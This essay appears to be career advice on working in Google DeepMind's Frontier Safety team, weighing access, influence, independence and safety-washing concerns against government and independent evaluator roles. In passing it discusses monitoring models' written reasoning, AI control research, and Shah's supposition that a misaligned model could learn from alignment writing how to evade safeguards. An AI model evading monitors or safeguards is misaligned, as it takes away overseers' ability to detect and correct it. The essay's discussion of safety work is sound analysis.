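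A good first project would be to model one threshold from the framework in detail. For the cyber threshold, the researcher could choose a type of attack, break it into steps, and estimate how much an AI model would help with each step and how much a given safeguard would reduce the expected harm. The estimates will be rough, but readers can argue with them, and the researcher would learn whether they enjoy this sort of work.

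Missing one posting for any of these roles isn't a serious setback. Google DeepMind posted the Risk Assessment job on 23 December 2025, and a similar one appeared about six months later, after the first advertisement had closed. Google advertised the London Mitigations job twice in ten weeks, perhaps because it was hiring several people or having trouble finding one.

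## What are the arguments for and against taking such a job?

The argument for taking a Frontier Safety job is that Google will build some of the world's most powerful AI systems regardless of who works there, and that a fairly small group of insiders can make those systems safer. Most of the evidence that insiders make a difference comes from the people hiring them. The argument against is that Google has the final say over everything the group produces, and that employing the group makes Google look more responsible.

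### Does the work change anything?

Rohin Shah wrote in February 2025 that Google's actions typically affect policy more than the same actions by a smaller AI company. Farquhar and Shah repeated this claim in July 2026 and attributed the effect to Google's reputation for seriousness. If they are right, a good safeguard at Google has value beyond preventing harm from Gemini, because regulators and rivals may copy it.

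Public evidence for this is patchy. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI member, reports that Google was only the third frontier AI company to adopt a safety framework. Google was the first to include misalignment in its framework, but that doesn't show that anyone followed its example. The capability score that ASAT developed with Epoch AI is better evidence, because Epoch's own index is now based on it.

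Shah and Farquhar also credit their team with helping to persuade the field that a model's written reasoning is worth keeping readable, so that people can monitor it. In July they described a "tentative industry consensus" on this, but it was evidently fragile. By September, Shah and Anca Dragan were publicly criticising OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. They wrote that competition could weaken companies' incentive to be transparent, and that regulation could help.

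The team's claim that the framework got mitigations started early is plausible but hard to check. The alert thresholds could have that effect, and Shah and Farquhar cite the production probes as an example. But nobody outside Google can tell what the company would have done without the framework.

The claim about access is the strongest. An outsider can't build tests from GDM's private code or look up how much Gemini has sped up Google's researchers. Access matters most for Risk Assessment and Loss of Control. It matters less for other safety research, and ASAT has advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. When Wiblin asked Shah which external research had helped GDM most, Shah chose Redwood Research's work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, which Redwood did without being part of an AI company.

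It is also unclear how much one more hire adds. In February 2025, Shah called people the team's biggest bottleneck by far, and guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same increase in computing power. Yet GDM was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI in December 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. Each hire matters a great deal if few candidates are good enough, but if the team has a fixed number of places, a successful applicant mostly displaces the runner-up, adding only the difference between them.

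### How much can an employee do with the framework?

If an engineer in Risk Assessment concludes that the next Gemini is too dangerous to release, they can point to the framework. Under it, Google may release a model that has reached a CCL only after Google's governance function accepts the remaining risk. But Google wrote the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can change the rules. It also reviews the framework, and its own compliance with it, at least once a year.

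Google may also set security for a model's weights below the recommended level if that matches the protection other companies give similar models, or if Google thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Google considers rival models in order to judge marginal risk, the harm that one more release would add. If a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, an attacker can already use that one. As a made-up example, if 100 people a year wanted an AI's help with an attack and a rival's model would already help 95 of them, even a Gemini model with no safeguards could help at most five more people.

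That reasoning works for one company alone, but if the rival makes the same calculation about Gemini, neither company has much reason to improve. Google acknowledges part of this problem in its framework, where it writes that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them, which an employee can't make happen from inside one company.

This argument applies less to Loss of Control engineers. Google lists rivals' safeguards as a factor when it judges deployment mitigations for misuse, but not for ML R&D or misalignment. A competitor's badly monitored agent doesn't make Google's own agents any safer to use.

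The framework doesn't name who decides, and it offers little outside accountability. Google can involve outside experts "as needed", but the GovAI member points out that the framework doesn't explain when Google would do so or what the experts would be shown. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The GovAI member still considers version 3.1 a meaningful improvement, mainly because of the new TCLs and stronger security.

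The framework may also have some legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under SB 53, a Californian law, and the EU's AI Act. Google doesn't appear to have done this, so its framework probably serves as both company policy and a legal compliance document. An employee who objects to a breach of the framework is in a stronger position if they can say it may be illegal as well as against company policy.

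In Wiblin's interview, Shah argued that companies shouldn't commit to particular safety measures because the research keeps changing. A few years ago, for example, some researchers wanted to add more writing about alignment to the training data so that models could help with alignment research. Many would now filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. Shah would rather people built up expert oversight of the companies.

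This is a good reason not to fix technical methods in advance, but a weaker reason for leaving out who can block a release, since that doesn't need to change with each new research result.

Shah also thinks the safety community overemphasises tests before release, which matters to anyone considering Risk Assessment. Shah expects models' abilities to grow fairly smoothly, so a sudden jump from one model to the next is unlikely. A model's tendency to misbehave can change much more, and Shah does want tests for present-day harms, such as inciting violence, before every launch. Shah said that Google won't launch a model if those results are bad enough. That is encouraging, but those tests are separate from the framework's.

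### What outside graders think

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. GDM scored 1.76 out of 4, a C-, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July. A year later it scored 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). It came third both times, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but improved more than either. OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Anthropic from 2.64 to 2.66.

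The grades were worse for "existential safety", the category that matters most to Frontier Safety. All eight companies got a D or an F in the December 2025 edition, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 the institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This counts against the idea that good policies at one company reliably spread to the others.

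For the December edition, the graders relied on public material and companies' survey answers, so they could easily have missed good safeguards that a company kept private. This could matter for GDM because Shah and Farquhar say most of ASAT's work on mitigations is unpublished. The possibility of private safeguards doesn't excuse the low grades for existential safety, an area in which Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely.

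### Lending Google a good name

Someone who thinks nobody should be racing to build AGI may worry that a respected safety team makes the race look responsible. Shah answered the charge of "safety washing" in February 2025 by noting that DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when being open about that interest hurt a young company's prospects. Shah was also unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had on its own team. The first framework also needed support from many people across Google, before the company had signed the international Seoul commitments on AI safety.

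This is good evidence that the founders were sincere, but they have less control than they did. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become GDM's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to 赵's *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to the head of Alphabet, and the change draws DeepMind further into Google's commercial business. Hassabis was still in charge when Farquhar and Shah wrote that the team had "significant leadership support".

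The change may be small. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said that Kavukcuoglu had already been running GDM's research for quite some time. Shane Legg, another founder, is still there and said in September that AI's abilities must not get ahead of safety.

Shah's answer doesn't fully settle this, because even a sincere team can lend its employer credibility. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how dangerous the default path is. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not the default outcome, and on that view steady improvements to Gemini are well worth making. Someone who expects catastrophe unless companies slow down will value those improvements less and worry more about the credibility the team gives the company.

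### Dissent and departures

Some GDM staff have left over worries of this kind. Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* names two researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels. Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research. Engels, who had worked on the AGI safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

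Robert O'Callahan, whose team was developing chips to make AI run faster and more cheaply, also resigned in September because AI was moving too fast. O'Callahan thought the tech workers who warn about AI were sincere, and had seen no solid evidence that they were exaggerating the danger to raise share prices or shut out competitors (凤凰网, *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职*, 2026).

An applicant can learn something about the mood at GDM from these departures, but little about Frontier Safety. The reported reasons concern the speed of AI progress, and there is little public evidence that anyone in Frontier Safety has protested that Google ignored a risk assessment. Such disputes may be rare, or they may stay private.

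Google planned to move the responsibility team, which has about 90 people, into global affairs. DIGITIMES reported internal concerns that the move could make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. This is the closest thing to public dissent about risk assessment. An applicant has reason to ask who the hiring manager reports to, and whether that has changed since August.

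### Bureaucracy and unpublished work

Shah conceded in February 2025 that bureaucracy sometimes blocks things at GDM "for silly reasons", but thought people in AI safety greatly exaggerated the problem. The team takes important cases to someone more senior, and people can work on other projects while they wait. As a rough check on productivity, Shah noted that GDM and Anthropic had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, even though Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team.

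Shah called that a very dumb baseline, and it is even worse for Frontier Safety, whose main products are assessments and safeguards. Delays probably also hurt more there, because a researcher can switch to another paper for a month, but a safeguard is needed by the time the model is released.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah gave a better reason to put up with the slowness. Gemini is a single model that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as running quickly, speaking many languages and following instructions. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of these other requirements, so Google can make only a few such changes at a time. Shah therefore advises outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic. The companies care, but they are busy, and anyone who wants a change has to show exactly what to do and why it won't break anything else.

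Someone inside can do that testing and then push the change through. Although the bureaucracy will make some people miserable, on this view it is part of why the job is valuable, since many people have ideas for making Gemini safer but few can implement them.

Secrecy around mitigations is justified because a detailed description of a filter would help people get past it. But a Mitigations engineer may leave after three years with little to show the next employer. The researchers who worked on probes did publish some of what they learned, so candidates may want to ask in the interview what the team expects to be able to publish.

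### Doing similar work elsewhere

The main alternatives are government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent groups that test models or study safeguards. This comparison is partly inference, and employers vary a lot.

| | Google | Government institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | unreleased models, training details, internal records | whatever companies agree to share, possibly from several of them | usually less, apart from models anyone can download |
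| Independence | Google pays the staff and judges their findings | free of the companies, but answers to a government | free to criticise, but may need companies' cooperation |
| Influence | can change Gemini directly | can inform regulation and advise several companies | depends on companies or governments taking up its work |

These jobs overlap more than they appear to in the table. ASAT and UK AISI have together studied the practical difficulties of monitoring AI agents, and Redwood's methods influenced how Shah thinks about control.

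The choice also depends on which Frontier Safety job someone is considering. Mitigations has no close equivalent outside Google, because only Google can change Gemini's filters or suspend its users. Risk Assessment is easier to do elsewhere, and an outside tester can compare several companies' models, though with less knowledge of each. Risk modelling needs the least access. The GovAI member found the gaps in Google's framework by reading it, and could publish the criticism without asking Google.

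People can also move between these employers. Farquhar and Shah say that many of ASAT's former members still work full-time on safety, some elsewhere in GDM and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI. They give no numbers, and they are unlikely to say much in a hiring post about people who left the field. Still, spending a few years at GDM evidently doesn't prevent people from moving into government work.

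### The White House deadline

Google and five other companies (Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must also announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

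The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies and the government also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The deadline may not create many jobs at GDM, because Google could probably name its existing safety teams as the internal team. Demand seems more likely to grow at the auditors, because six companies need an auditor at about the same time and few people have experience testing frontier models or judging a safety case. Some of the obvious recruits already work in Frontier Safety, so Google may have to replace any who leave. It may also need more people who can write up risk assessments for an outsider to check.

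The auditors could affect the job more. If Google lets them examine how it applies the framework, someone outside the company will read a Risk Assessment engineer's findings. If Google gives them a narrower task, the engineer will still depend on the same unnamed governance function.
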